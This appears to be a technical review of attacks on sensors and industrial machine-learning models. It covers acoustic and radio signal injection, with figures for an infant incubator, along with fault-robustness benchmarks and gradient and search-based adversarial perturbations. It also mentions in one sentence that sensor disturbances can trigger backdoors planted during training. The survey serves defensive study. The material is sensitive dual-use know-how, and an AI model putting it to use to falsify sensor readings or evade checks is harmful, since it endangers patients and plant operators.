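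Xiao and colleagues generalise this with a grid of seven forms of energy: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell represents a conversion from one form to another. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of these conversions can turn a signal that an attacker can send into a voltage. One attack on microphones, for example, converted light into heat, heat into motion and motion into voltage.

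A designer can use the grid as a list of possibilities to rule out, many of them unlikely. Heat shifts the output of many circuits, but Xiao and colleagues know of no attack that uses it directly, since heat is hard to send over a distance and slow to change. They also observe that ordinary radio interference seldom affects micro-mechanical sensing structures themselves, probably because these are only micrometres across. In the pump monitor, the accelerometer's mass would be exposed mainly to sound, and the wire from the accelerometer to the amplifier mainly to radio waves. A closed housing would keep light out.

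### Accelerometers under sound

*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) reports the broadest test of accelerometers, covering two chips of each of 20 models from five manufacturers. The chips lay still in a soundproof chamber, 10 centimetres below a loudspeaker that played a series of pure tones at about 110 decibels. The team took 256 readings at each tone and recorded an effect if their average or spread changed by at least 0.1 g.

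Fifteen of the 20 models (75%) gave fluctuating false readings, which the team attributes to filters that let the tone through to the converter. Thirteen (65%) gave readings with a shifted average, which the team attributes to clipping in the amplifier. Eleven models did both, and three did neither. The largest false reading ranged from 0.13 g in one model to 7.9 g in another. The pump normally vibrates at 0.3 g, so an error of 0.13 g might go unnoticed, while an error of 7.9 g would completely mask this vibration.

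Trippel and colleagues then tried to make the sensors output a curve that spelled the word WALNUT. When the attack relied on aliasing, the digital sensors followed the curve for only one or two seconds, because their converters sampled at slightly irregular intervals. Two analogue sensors connected to a steadier converter followed it for tens of seconds. Clipping does not depend on the sampling times, so attacks that used it could last indefinitely. Even one second of control is enough to defeat the pump monitor's rule of three identical labels, which takes 0.6 seconds.

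In a separate test, the team put an accelerometer on a vibrating platform and played sound at it. The output was the sum of the real vibration and the false one. This matters for the pump monitor, which measures real vibration, because most of the sensors in the survey were measuring only gravity. The team also used a five-dollar loudspeaker to add about 3,000 false steps an hour to a fitness tracker, and steered a toy car by manipulating the accelerometer in the phone that controlled it. They did not attack an industrial machine in these tests.

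The 75% is the share of tested models that reacted to loud sound at very close range, not the chance that an attack would succeed. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the others, so a manufacturer that uses larger parts may face a different risk. The two chips of each model behaved identically, which suggests that an attacker could learn a lot from a purchased copy.

### The three inputs of a converter

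Electromagnetic interference can reach more parts of the signal chain than sound can. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 publications and fitted them into one model. It centres on the sampler, the circuit that turns a voltage into a number, which in a sensor is usually the analogue-to-digital converter. A sampler has three electrical inputs:

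- the signal V, which is the voltage to be measured
- the reference R, against which the sampler compares V
- the clock C, which sets the moment of each measurement

For a converter with N bits, the output is

sample = round((2^N − 1) × V/R)

with V/R limited to values between 0 and 1. Take a 12-bit converter with a signal of 1.00 volt and a reference of 2.50 volts. It outputs 4,095 × 0.4 = 1,638. If interference adds 0.25 volts to the signal, the output rises to 2,048. If interference leaves the signal alone and lowers the reference to 2.00 volts, the output is also 2,048. A check of the signal wire would find nothing wrong in that case.

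Interference with the clock makes the converter measure a correct voltage at the wrong time. If the pump monitor's clock runs 4% fast while its software still assumes 10,000 samples a second, a bearing vibration at 1,000 Hz appears at about 962 Hz, which may be in a different frequency band. Most signal-injection experiments have changed V, and Jiang and colleagues found only a few recent ones that change R. Work on clocks has focused on causing faults in processors.

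For the signal input, they write the voltage under attack as

V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

Here V_adv is the signal the attacker transmits, and T describes how it changes on the way, including the effects of distance, angle, housing and wiring. The attacker chooses V_adv but can rarely calculate T in advance.

This is why Jiang and colleagues separate disrupting attacks from controlling ones. A disrupting attack only has to make the reading wrong, and a continuous tone at roughly the right frequency can do that without any timing. A controlling attack has to produce a particular reading, which requires the right signal strength at the converter and often the right timing, so the attacker has to know much more about the device. Nearly all the controlling attacks in the review assume that the attacker can watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal. They also tend to work only on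 stationary targets, since a small change in distance or angle changes T.

For the pump monitor, a false alarm would be easier to cause than a missed fault. Almost any strong added signal could make a healthy motor look unusual. To make a worn bearing look healthy, the attacker would have to cancel its vibration with a signal of the right strength and phase, or find a weakness in the model that a simpler signal can exploit.

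### Temperature sensors under radio interference

Temperature readings are easier to control than vibration readings, because a constant offset is enough. Tu and colleagues produced such an offset through the rectification effect. They first injected interference by wire at different points of a simple thermistor circuit, so that they knew how much power went in. At some frequencies the output shifted by a steady amount with almost no extra noise, upwards or downwards depending on the frequency. They then sent the interference through the air and found the same kind of shift.

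Tu and colleagues next tested sensors and finished products, using a transmitter no stronger than a handheld radio. From three metres away, it lowered the reading of an unshielded thermocouple by about 56 degrees Celsius. For five of the finished products, the table lists the largest errors they produced with the antenna 10 centimetres from the device, and the greatest distance at which they expected the reading to change by at least half a degree.

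| Device | False rise at 10 cm (°C) | False fall at 10 cm (°C) | Distance for a 0.5 °C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant incubator | 58.4 | 15.9 | 5.8 m |
| Laboratory oven | 42.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 m |
| Laboratory cooling incubator | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 m |
| Manufacturing thermal chamber | 3.35 | 2.88 | 0.3 m |
| 3D printer | 10 | none given | 0.25 m |

The infant incubator heats or cools its cabin to keep the measured skin temperature at a set value, so a false reading can change the cabin's actual temperature. A falsely high reading caused it to cool the cabin from 36 to 29 degrees, close to room temperature. A falsely low reading caused it to heat the cabin to 38.5 degrees in less than ten minutes.

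The incubator sounds an alarm when the skin reading is more than one degree from the set value. But the controller's heating and cooling pull the false reading back towards the set value, so the alarm can stay silent while the real temperature drifts away. A separate air sensor triggers another alarm above 38.5 degrees, which limited the undetected heating, but the incubator has no corresponding alarm for cold.

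### Experiments on industrial equipment

Manufacturers use thermal chambers like the one in the table to test products at set temperatures. The interference moved the chamber's reading by only about three degrees, from very close by. Three inexpensive process controllers, small units that read a temperature probe and switch a heater or cooler, were affected much more. At 10 centimetres, the false reading on two of them exceeded the top of the measuring range. The interference caused a half-degree error at distances of 0.9, 11.5 and 16.2 metres, though Tu and colleagues had to extrapolate the longest distances because their room was too small.

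Wiring probably explains part of this spread. Tu and colleagues note that external probes and their cables usually make a device more susceptible. Metal panels block some interference, but they have gaps. The laboratory oven had metal panels and foil around most of its sensor wire, but interference still reached it from more than three metres away.

The type of probe is a poor predictor of vulnerability to interference. Tu and colleagues connected PT100 probes, platinum resistance thermometers that are common in industry, to a small amplifier board. Interference sent through the air over a wide range of frequencies never produced a stable false temperature, but interference fed directly into the terminals did. Yet one of the two controllers that went beyond their range also used a resistance probe. The amplifier, cable and housing can therefore matter as much as the sensing element, and a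 test of one PT100 input is weak evidence about another.

For other industrial targets, Jiang and colleagues compare what each experiment achieved and how the interference got in. They class a 2022 attack on an industrial camera and the work on power inverters, including a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, as controlling attacks. The camera attack had to affect many samples in a coordinated way, because a camera digitizes a whole array of pixels. They class the experiments on an infrared sensor, a valve and a power converter as disrupting attacks. The infrared sensor picked up a magnetic field at close range, and the valve received interference through a power cable.

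That comparison shows that interference can enter all five kinds of equipment, but it doesn't give the size of the errors or the number of units in each experiment. Barua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which a magnetic field near a solar inverter falsified its current sensing and shut down a weak micro-grid, a small local electricity network. A stronger grid might have kept running. They also used sound to falsify pressure readings in a negative-pressure room, where low air pressure keeps contaminated air from escaping.

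### Distance, cost and the need for a copy

Most published electromagnetic attacks were carried out at arm's length or closer. According to Jiang and colleagues, attacks have reached 7 centimetres through electric fields and 15 centimetres through magnetic fields. Radio waves travel further, and some experiments have exceeded six metres, but most were done at close range. Xiao and colleagues give record distances of 7.7 metres for sound attacks on motion sensors and 25 metres for a laser attack on a microphone. A laser attack needs a steady mount and a clear line of sight to a light-sensitive part of the target.

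Interference through cables is harder to rank by range. Xiao and colleagues rate its range as relatively long because the signal travels well along a wire, while Jiang and colleagues rate it as the shortest because the attacker needs physical access to a connected cable. Both are right, but the first rating refers to distance along the cable and the second to the attacker's distance from it. In a plant, it is useful to ask who can reach any part of the cable that supplies the sensor, including a socket in another room.

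Jiang and colleagues found that researchers often assume a stronger transmitter would extend the range but have rarely tested this. In open air, sound loses 20 decibels between 10 centimetres and one metre, so a loudspeaker a metre away would need a hundred times the acoustic power to expose a chip to the 110 decibels used in the sound experiment. Factory noise might mask some of that sound from people, but a machine housing would block some of it from reaching the sensor.

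For radio interference, the model in *Trick or Heat?* predicts that the false offset is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but the measurements follow this only loosely. Between one and two metres, the largest false rise in the infant incubator's skin temperature fell from 8.5 to 4.2 degrees, about half its value instead of the predicted quarter. Between 0.1 and 3 metres, the unshielded thermocouple's error fell from 909 to 56 degrees, a factor of 16 instead of the predicted 900. Very strong interference produces less offset than the formula predicts, and reflections inside a room can strengthen or weaken the signal. An extrapolated range of 16 metres could therefore be too short or too long.

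Cost estimates have a similar weakness, because the price of a published set-up is better evidence of what research costs than of what a repeat attack would cost. Xiao and colleagues rate the equipment for radio attacks as generally expensive and bulky, and put some laboratory set-ups in their highest class, above $10,000. But a researcher who needs to search many frequencies buys a versatile instrument, while an attacker who already knows which signal works could use something much simpler.

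The search usually requires a copy of the target. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain and study a similar sensor, and the inverter attack by Yang and colleagues assumes that the attacker has a replica of the device. Getting a copy is a modest obstacle if the target is a mass-produced controller, but a serious one if it is custom equipment. Even with a perfect copy, the attacker doesn't know how the target is installed. Cable routes and cabinets change T, and mounting can create new weaknesses. Developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because the whole system resonated.

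These experiments don't establish how likely an attack is to succeed in a plant. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in their survey that researchers mostly judged attacks qualitatively, by whether the system did the wrong thing. Seven years later, Jiang and colleagues find it nearly impossible to compare attack distances between studies because the equipment and set-ups differ so much. They ask experimenters to report success rates over repeated trials. Without those rates, readers may be unable to tell an attack that works every time from one that works once in fifty attempts.

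### Control loops, combined sensors and AI perception

A false reading also has to get through the rest of the system before it causes harm. Xiao and colleagues found that each of three common features of such systems can stop some attacks but not others.

The first obstacle is feedback control, because a controller that corrects small disturbances can also absorb a rapidly alternating false signal. Drone flight controllers, for example, tolerate most of the oscillations above 5 Hz that sound induces in gyroscopes. A false signal alternating at 100 Hz would hardly affect a tank heater either, since the heater cannot respond that fast. But feedback makes a steady offset worse, because the controller moves the real quantity away from its correct value, as in the incubator.

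Errors in a rate are especially troublesome because they accumulate. If a flow meter reads one litre a minute too low and the controller uses it to calculate the volume in a tank, that volume will be wrong by 60 litres after an hour.

Combining sensors that respond to different signals makes an attack harder. Motion sensors of different types usually have different resonant frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to affect them all. Interference on a shared power line, however, can reach every sensor connected to it.

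The way a system combines sensor readings can also give one sensor too much influence. Many systems weight each sensor by the inverse of its variance (the square of its typical error). Suppose one thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 degrees and another has one of 1 degree. The weights are then 100 to 1, and a false shift of 10 degrees in the more accurate thermometer moves the combined estimate by 9.9 degrees. Xiao and colleagues cite a similar effect in self-driving cars. When the laser scanner and motion sensors gave uncertain readings, satellite positioning dominated the estimate, and falsified satellite signals could control it.

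Machine-learning models can be difficult to fool by physical means, because the relation between a raw signal and the model's output is complex. Voice commands injected with ultrasound, for instance, do not easily pass a system that checks who is speaking. Limited noise may also leave a neural network's output unchanged. An attacker can get around this by optimising the physical signal, trying many variations and keeping those that move the model's output in the desired direction. Attackers can sometimes do this without knowing how the model works. Other attacks use a sensor disturbance to trigger a backdoor planted during training.

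The effect of a sensor error on an industrial classifier depends on more than the error's size. As long as the amplifier and converter stay within their range, subtracting the average from each batch removes a constant offset of 5 g but leaves a false 100 Hz vibration of 0.4 g, which is less than a tenth as large. Trippel and colleagues' survey measured accelerometer output without feeding it to a bearing classifier, so the results don't show which false readings would have changed a label.

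## Dataset experiments with faulty and noisy readings

Researchers can measure how a model responds to false readings without touching a sensor. They take recorded data, add an error in software and compare the model's output with and without it. They know the exact size of the error and can repeat the test thousands of times.

### Eight sensor faults

Suppose an oil thermometer's correct readings over six minutes are 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70 degrees. In the table, x is the true reading, x′ is the faulty reading, and t is the step, counted from 0 to 5.

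| Fault | Rule in this example | Faulty readings |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x′ = x + 3 | 63, 65, 67, 69, 71, 73 |
| Drift | x′ = x + t | 60, 63, 66, 69, 72, 75 |
| Attenuation | x′ = 60 + 0.5 (x − 60) | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 |
| Noise | x′ = x + a random error | 61, 60, 65, 67, 66, 71 |
| Spike | x′ = x + 20, at step 3 only | 60, 62, 64, 86, 68, 70 |
| Stuck value | steps 2 to 4 repeat step 1 | 60, 62, 62, 62, 62, 70 |
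| Missing data | no reading at steps 2 to 4 | 60, 62, –, –, –, 70 |
| Timing error | x′ at step t is x at time t/2 | 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65 |

The timing error could arise if the sensor samples twice as fast as the software assumes. In this example it produces the same six numbers as attenuation, although the two would differ on a signal that rises and falls. Missing data can also look like a stuck value, because many live systems fill a gap with the last valid reading. A device that does this could flag the gap to the model, but a stuck sensor leaves no gap, so detecting it would require a separate check.

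### How SensorFault-Bench measures the damage

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models on simulated faults with a public benchmark, SensorFault-Bench. Two of the team had already worked on an ABB-led study of data quality, *Measuring the Robustness of ML Models Against Data Quality Issues* (Dix, Manca and colleagues, 2023), which gradually degraded industrial recordings and measured the effect on models that classify them. The ABB-led study compared only models, while SensorFault-Bench also compares ways of making them more robust.

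All four datasets contain hourly readings. Each model receives the last 96 hours from every sensor and predicts the quantities in the table.

| Dataset | Input channels | What the model predicts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 12 | fine-particle pollution | 6 hours |
| Wind turbine | 65 | electrical power | 6 hours |
| Electricity transformer | 7 | all 7 channels | 96 hours |
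| Freeway traffic | 862 | all 862 channels | 96 hours |

The benchmark has eight fault scenarios, and a severity s between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each. At s = 1, a constant offset, which the benchmark calls "Drift", reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings, while noise reaches 1 standard deviation and a spike reaches 7.5. Attenuation shrinks the signal to a quarter of its original size. Two timing scenarios stretch half of the 96-hour window up to fivefold or compress it up to tenfold. A stuck sensor can stay frozen for almost the whole window, and missing data can remove about half of it on all channels at once. Drift that grows over time appears only in a separate set of training faults.

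In every scenario except missing data, the severity also sets how many sensors are faulty, from a single one up to half of those with continuous readings. Windmann and colleagues drew 10,000 test windows per dataset and chose a random severity for each window and scenario. They changed only the past readings and compared every forecast with the values originally recorded for the following hours. The degradation is

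D = (mean squared error with the fault) / (mean squared error without it)

A value of 1 means the fault did no harm on average. A model's overall score is its D in the worst of the eight scenarios.

For the wind turbine, a naive forecaster predicts that power will stay at its latest reading for the next six hours. Its mean squared error on clean data is 0.389, measured in standardised units. Noise, its worst scenario, raises the error to 0.514, so D = 0.514/0.389 = 1.32. Because the errors are squared, the typical error grows by only about 15% (√1.32 ≈ 1.15).

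The benchmark's rules account for this increase. Noise of strength s on the power sensor adds s² to the forecaster's squared error, and noise on the other 64 channels does nothing because the forecaster ignores them. The power sensor is among the faulty ones with a probability of about s/2. Averaged over all severities, the increase is

∫₀¹ s² × (s/2) ds = 1/8 = 0.125

which is the difference between 0.514 and 0.389. On average the noise reaches the power sensor in only a quarter of the windows. In those windows the error rises to about 0.89, more than double, and in the rest it doesn't change. A score of 1.32 can therefore hide serious errors in the cases where the fault hits the sensor that matters.

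### Why the best model on clean data may not be the best under faults

On each dataset, Windmann and colleagues trained the linear model DLinear and four neural networks of different designs. For reference, they added a naive forecaster that repeats the latest reading or the previous day's readings. They also tested Chronos-2, a foundation model pretrained for general forecasting, without training it on these datasets. The table gives the results for two datasets, with the error on faulty data taken from each model's worst scenario.

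| Model | Wind: clean error | Wind: faulty error | Wind: D | Traffic: clean error | Traffic: faulty error | Traffic: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.389 | 0.514 | 1.32 | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |
| DLinear | 0.340 | 0.428 | 1.26 | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.18 |
| GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 | 0.726 | 0.932 | 1.28 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18 | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| TSMixer | 0.353 | 0.443 | 1.26 | 0.631 | 0.814 | 1.29 |
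| PatchTST | 0.354 | 0.426 | 1.20 | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.16 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |

On the wind data, ModernTCN has the lowest error with clean readings and GRU has the lowest with faulty ones. On the traffic data, PatchTST is clearly best with clean readings, but ModernTCN does better than PatchTST when readings are faulty. The best model on the transformer data also differs between clean and faulty readings. The Beijing data is the only dataset where the same model, GRU, has the lowest error in both conditions.

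A model can score better on clean data by relying heavily on the most informative input. Suppose one forecaster uses only the latest reading and another averages the last four. The second reacts later to changes, so their squared errors on clean data might be 0.30 and 0.36. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to every reading raises the first forecaster's squared error by 1 but the second's by only 1/4, to 1.30 and 0.61. Someone choosing between them by their error on clean data would pick the first, even though its error on noisy data is more than twice as large.

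The PatchTST results are good evidence that clean data may not reveal such a weakness at all. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and selection with three random seeds. On the Beijing data, PatchTST's clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but its worst D was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They then examined 14 versions from the second run whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. The version selected on clean data was the most fragile. Four of the 14 were especially sensitive to a single spike and had an average D of 2.39, while the other ten averaged 1.33.

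Chronos-2 was not both accurate and robust on any of the four datasets. On the Beijing data it was about as accurate as repeating the latest reading (0.349 against 0.353), and on the wind data it was slightly less accurate. Its D was fairly low on both. On the transformer and traffic data it was reasonably accurate with clean readings but had the highest D of all seven models, each time because of stuck sensors. Windmann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a model without training on the plant's own data has to infer from context whether a flat signal means a steady process or a failed sensor.

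The ratio D can mislead because it depends on the model's error without faults. On the traffic data, the naive forecaster has a much lower D than PatchTST, but its error under faults is twice as large. On an easy task, D can be high because the error without faults is small. In an additional test, the models predicted only the transformer's oil temperature, six hours ahead. Noise raised the naive forecaster's error from 0.021 to 0.160, so D was about 7.5. This increase of 0.139 is close to the 0.125 on the wind data, where D was only 1.32. For a decision about a real device, the error under faults is usually more useful than the ratio.

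The most harmful fault also depends on the task. Noise and other errors in the values generally do the most damage when the models predict a single quantity, while missing data and stuck sensors usually do the most when they predict every channel. The transformer data suggests that the number of predicted quantities matters. When the models predicted only the oil temperature instead of every channel, with the forecast kept at 96 hours, the worst fault for all seven changed from a missing or stuck signal to an error in the values.

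General advice about architectures looks risky in light of an earlier benchmark from the same research group. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine architectures on six datasets with ten kinds of disturbance. Its robustness score runs from 0 for complete failure to 1 for no harm, so higher is better, unlike with D. The score is strict because it multiplies the results for all disturbances, so ten results of 0.9 give only 0.35. DLinear had the lowest clean error and the lowest robustness score, 0.28. LSTM, a recurrent network similar to GRU, had the highest score, 0.64, but its clean error was almost twice DLinear's. Recurrent networks also did well in parts of the 2026 benchmark, where GRU had the lowest D on two datasets. But DLinear, the least robust model in 2025, had the lowest D on the 2026 traffic data.

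### Training against faults

SensorFault-Bench also measures whether a remedy makes a model more robust than the same architecture without it. Five of the remedies work as follows:

- Adversarial training adds a small change to each training input, chosen to increase the model's error.
- Randomized training uses random changes instead.
- Fault augmentation trains the model on simulated sensor faults. Windmann and colleagues used seven types that differ from the eight test scenarios, so that a model could not simply learn the test.
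- An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models.
- Input normalization, in a form called RevIN, rescales each window by its own average and spread before the forecast and reverses the step afterwards.

The table shows how each remedy changed the worst-scenario D in the first of the three training runs, averaged over the architectures. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Beijing | Wind | Transformer | Traffic |
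|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| Randomized training | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

No remedy helped on every dataset in all three runs. Adversarial training was the most useful remedy where noise caused the damage. On the Beijing data, the five trained models had an average D of 1.38, so the reduction of 0.136 from adversarial training removed about a third of the harm. Adversarial training improved results on the Beijing and wind data in all three runs, but it also made results on the traffic data slightly worse in all three. Training on small changes to the values seems to prepare models poorly for sensors that freeze or stop reporting.

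Fault augmentation helped on all four datasets in the first run, but on the Beijing and wind data its effect changed sign between runs. On the transformer data it lowered D in every run, but by no more than 0.003. The reduction was consistent and noticeable only on the traffic data. Most of the average reduction there in the first run came from PatchTST, whose D fell by 0.174, while two of the other four architectures got slightly worse. Ensembles are a safer choice for general accuracy because they reduced the average clean error on every dataset in all three runs, though they did not always reduce D.

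RevIN increased the average D on every dataset in every run, even though it made the models more accurate on clean transformer and traffic data. A constant offset shows how this could happen. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, RevIN subtracts an average that is 3 degrees too high before the model makes its forecast, then adds the same average back. The forecast is therefore 3 degrees too high, and the model cannot use other sensors to correct it. Windmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not isolate the cause. Subtracting the average is less risky in a classifier such as the pump monitor, which never adds it back.

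The team also tried a form of randomized smoothing, which changed D by at most 0.021 on any dataset in the first run. Smoothing is meant to withstand small shifts, and a stuck sensor can change a window by far more.

Using faulty data to choose between trained versions of a model may help more than some of the remedies. When Windmann and colleagues selected versions by their error on faulty validation data, the reduction from fault augmentation grew from 0.039 to 0.090 on the Beijing data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data. However, the validation and test faults were of the same types, so the gain could be smaller for unanticipated faults.

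### How far simulated faults resemble real ones

SensorFault-Bench applies one type of fault at a time, but real faults can share a cause and occur together. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which low battery voltage affected every temperature channel at once. The benchmark partly reproduces this by giving several sensors the same fault, but it never combines a drifting sensor with a gap in the data.

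Windmann and colleagues set the final fault severities to make datasets comparable, not to estimate what happens in the field. Published fault sizes informed some of the limits, such as offsets of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value in aerospace sensors. When the team gave mild faults more weight, PatchTST replaced ModernTCN as the model with the lowest error on the faulty traffic data. Operators whose sensors rarely fail badly might therefore prefer a different model from operators whose sensors often do. The team says that the scores cannot certify safety or set operating limits, and recommends checking a model against recorded faults from the system it is meant for.

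The benchmark also has no control loop, so later readings stay as recorded whatever the model predicts. It can therefore understate the harm from a lasting error, as with the infant incubator whose controller cooled the cabin. It can also overstate the harm from a brief error, which may have little effect on a slow process.

The pump monitor also performs a different task. Models in the benchmark predict hourly values, while the monitor classifies vibration from a fifth of a second. A spike that spoils one of 96 hourly readings would affect only one of the 2,048 samples in the monitor's batch and might hardly change the batch's features. The benchmark's method would therefore apply to the monitor, but its numerical results would not.

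### Models on microcontrollers

Small devices often use quantization, which stores a model's weights and inputs as 8-bit numbers. Simple arithmetic suggests that rounding the inputs matters little. If 256 values cover the range from −4 to +4 standard deviations, the rounding error is at most 0.016 standard deviations, and the benchmark's largest offset is almost fifty times that. Quantization might even reduce a spike of 7.5 standard deviations, because the model cannot receive a value above 4. The effect of rounding inside the network is harder to predict. SensorFault-Bench did not include quantization among its methods, and Huckelberry and colleagues reported similar robustness for reduced-precision models against adversarial examples, not sensor faults. To measure the effect, a manufacturer would have to run the full-precision and 8-bit versions of its own model on the same faulty recordings.

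A small model can also become outdated while its sensor works perfectly. In concept drift, the relation between the readings and the correct answer changes, for instance when the pump starts moving a thicker liquid. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating such models through federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and a server combines the resulting models without collecting the raw readings. The paper's literature search on small models and wireless networks found 146 candidate works, of which only 12 dealt with concept drift.

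Updating a model on new readings can do harm if the readings changed because of sensor drift rather than concept drift. Suppose an accelerometer gradually loses 10% of its sensitivity and the model adapts to the weaker signal. When a technician replaces the sensor, the same healthy vibration produces a signal about 11% stronger than the one the model adapted to, and the monitor may report a fault. The device should therefore check its sensor against a reference before updating the model.

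Another approach is to let the device say when it is unsure. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, describe a method that needs only one run of the model per input. The device keeps the model's last 16 to 20 results in memory and compares each new result with those from one, two and four steps earlier. It calculates four quantities:

- how much the probabilities of the classes have changed
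- how much the model's internal features have changed
- how often the label has changed
- how low the model's confidence is in its current answer

A formula with weights fitted in advance combines these into one uncertainty score. The device combines the score with the model's current lack of confidence and compares the result with a threshold based on recent values. If the result is above the threshold, the device can withhold its output, up to a limit on how often it may do so. A component could switch to its safe output when this happens.

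Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on image and speech recognition with two microcontroller boards, the smaller of which had tens of kilobytes of working memory. They corrupted the inputs with noise, blur and other distortions. In the best case, a failure received a higher uncertainty score than a correct answer 92% of the time. The method typically took up 50 to 60% less space and ran 30 to 45% faster than ensembles and similar alternatives.

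Its memory use grows with W × (d + L), where W is the number of stored steps, d the number of features and L the number of classes. The in-sensor bearing classifier of Garavagno and colleagues distinguishes ten conditions and has about 1,024 bytes free. If it had 64 features and used one byte per value, storing 16 steps would take 16 × (64 + 10) = 1,184 bytes, slightly more than is available. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest compressing the features first. Reducing them to 16 would lower the requirement to 416 bytes, plus a little for the calculation itself.

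The method will probably detect noisy sensors better than stuck or slowly drifting ones. Noise that makes the labels flicker should raise the score quickly. But a stuck sensor gives the model the same input repeatedly, so the probabilities, features and label stop changing, and three of the four quantities fall to zero. If the model is confident in its wrong answer, the fourth is low too. A slow drift also changes little within four steps, and a threshold based on recent values gradually adapts to a lasting fault. A stuck accelerometer is easier to detect in the raw signal, because a working one always shows some noise. A counter that raises an alarm after a few hundred identical samples needs only a few bytes of memory.

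## Dataset experiments with deliberately chosen readings

An attacker can calculate which false readings would mislead a model most, whereas noise and sensor faults affect it at random. Researchers study such attacks by computing an adversarial perturbation, a size-limited change to the input that makes the output as wrong as possible, and adding it to recorded or simulated data. As the linear model with 100 inputs showed, a chosen change can do far more harm than random noise of the same size.

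### Computing the change

The calculation uses the gradient of the model's error, which gives the effect of a small rise in each reading. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. It moves every reading by the full permitted amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here x is the whole window of readings and J is the error. A window with 30 readings from each of ten sensors has 300 numbers, and each gets its own sign.

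Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇J(x_k)))

The projection Π moves any reading that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

Suppose an invented model predicts a machine's remaining life in cycles as 80 − 20u − 40uv, where u is temperature and v is vibration, both in standard deviations from their averages. The true readings are u = −0.1 and v = 0, so the prediction is 82. An attacker wants to lower it and may change each reading by up to 0.5. At the starting point, the prediction falls if the temperature goes up or the vibration goes down. One full step in these directions gives u = 0.4 and v = −0.5, and the prediction only falls to 80. Steps of 0.25 work much better:

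| Step | Temperature u | Vibration v | Predicted life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.10 | 0 | 82 |
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 64 |

Once the temperature is above average, more vibration lowers the prediction, so the best direction for v reverses, which a one-step attack does not account for. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) applied one-step and repeated attacks to models that predict the remaining life of turbofan engines. False readings from the repeated attack caused larger errors than those from the one-step attack when they were given to models other than the one they were computed for.

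Studies limit the size of changes to readings in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. A limit can apply to the change in each reading, the combined length of all changes or the number of readings changed. In *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead fix how far a fuel-cell model's prediction must move, then look for the smallest change that moves it that far and still obeys the cell's physical constraints.

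### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who cannot read the model's weights can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one reading at a time and comparing the outputs. Estimating one gradient for a window of 512 samples would take 1,024 runs, or about 11 minutes, on the in-sensor bearing classifier of Garavagno and colleagues. The device must also report probabilities or scores, because most small changes to a reading do not change the label.

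Other methods search for effective false readings without using gradients. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to attack four neural networks that replace a slow flow simulation of a heat exchanger. Engineers study this kind of heat exchanger for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network has 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and 100 values for the heat entering along the wall. It predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points, with an error of 1.3 to 1.5% on unaltered simulated data.

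The search method, differential evolution, starts with 40 random candidates when the attacker may falsify one input. Each candidate is an input to change and a false value for it. The program combines candidates into new ones, runs the network on them and keeps those that change the output most. A full search of 150 rounds runs the network about 6,000 times, which took about two minutes on a graphics processor. Every false value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average.

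Roy and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output changed by more than 30%. With three false inputs, the search succeeded against a network that reads the heat values in sequence in 94.5% of the 310 test cases, and against the other three designs in 13 to 25%. Random false values succeeded against the sequential network in only 1% of cases. A gradient attack did much worse than the search on this network, but it did better than the search on another design when ten inputs could change.

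With one false input, the search succeeded in 9 to 25% of cases. All the successful attacks produced outputs within three standard deviations of normal, so a common statistical check would have missed them. When three or more inputs were false, at most 28% passed that check.

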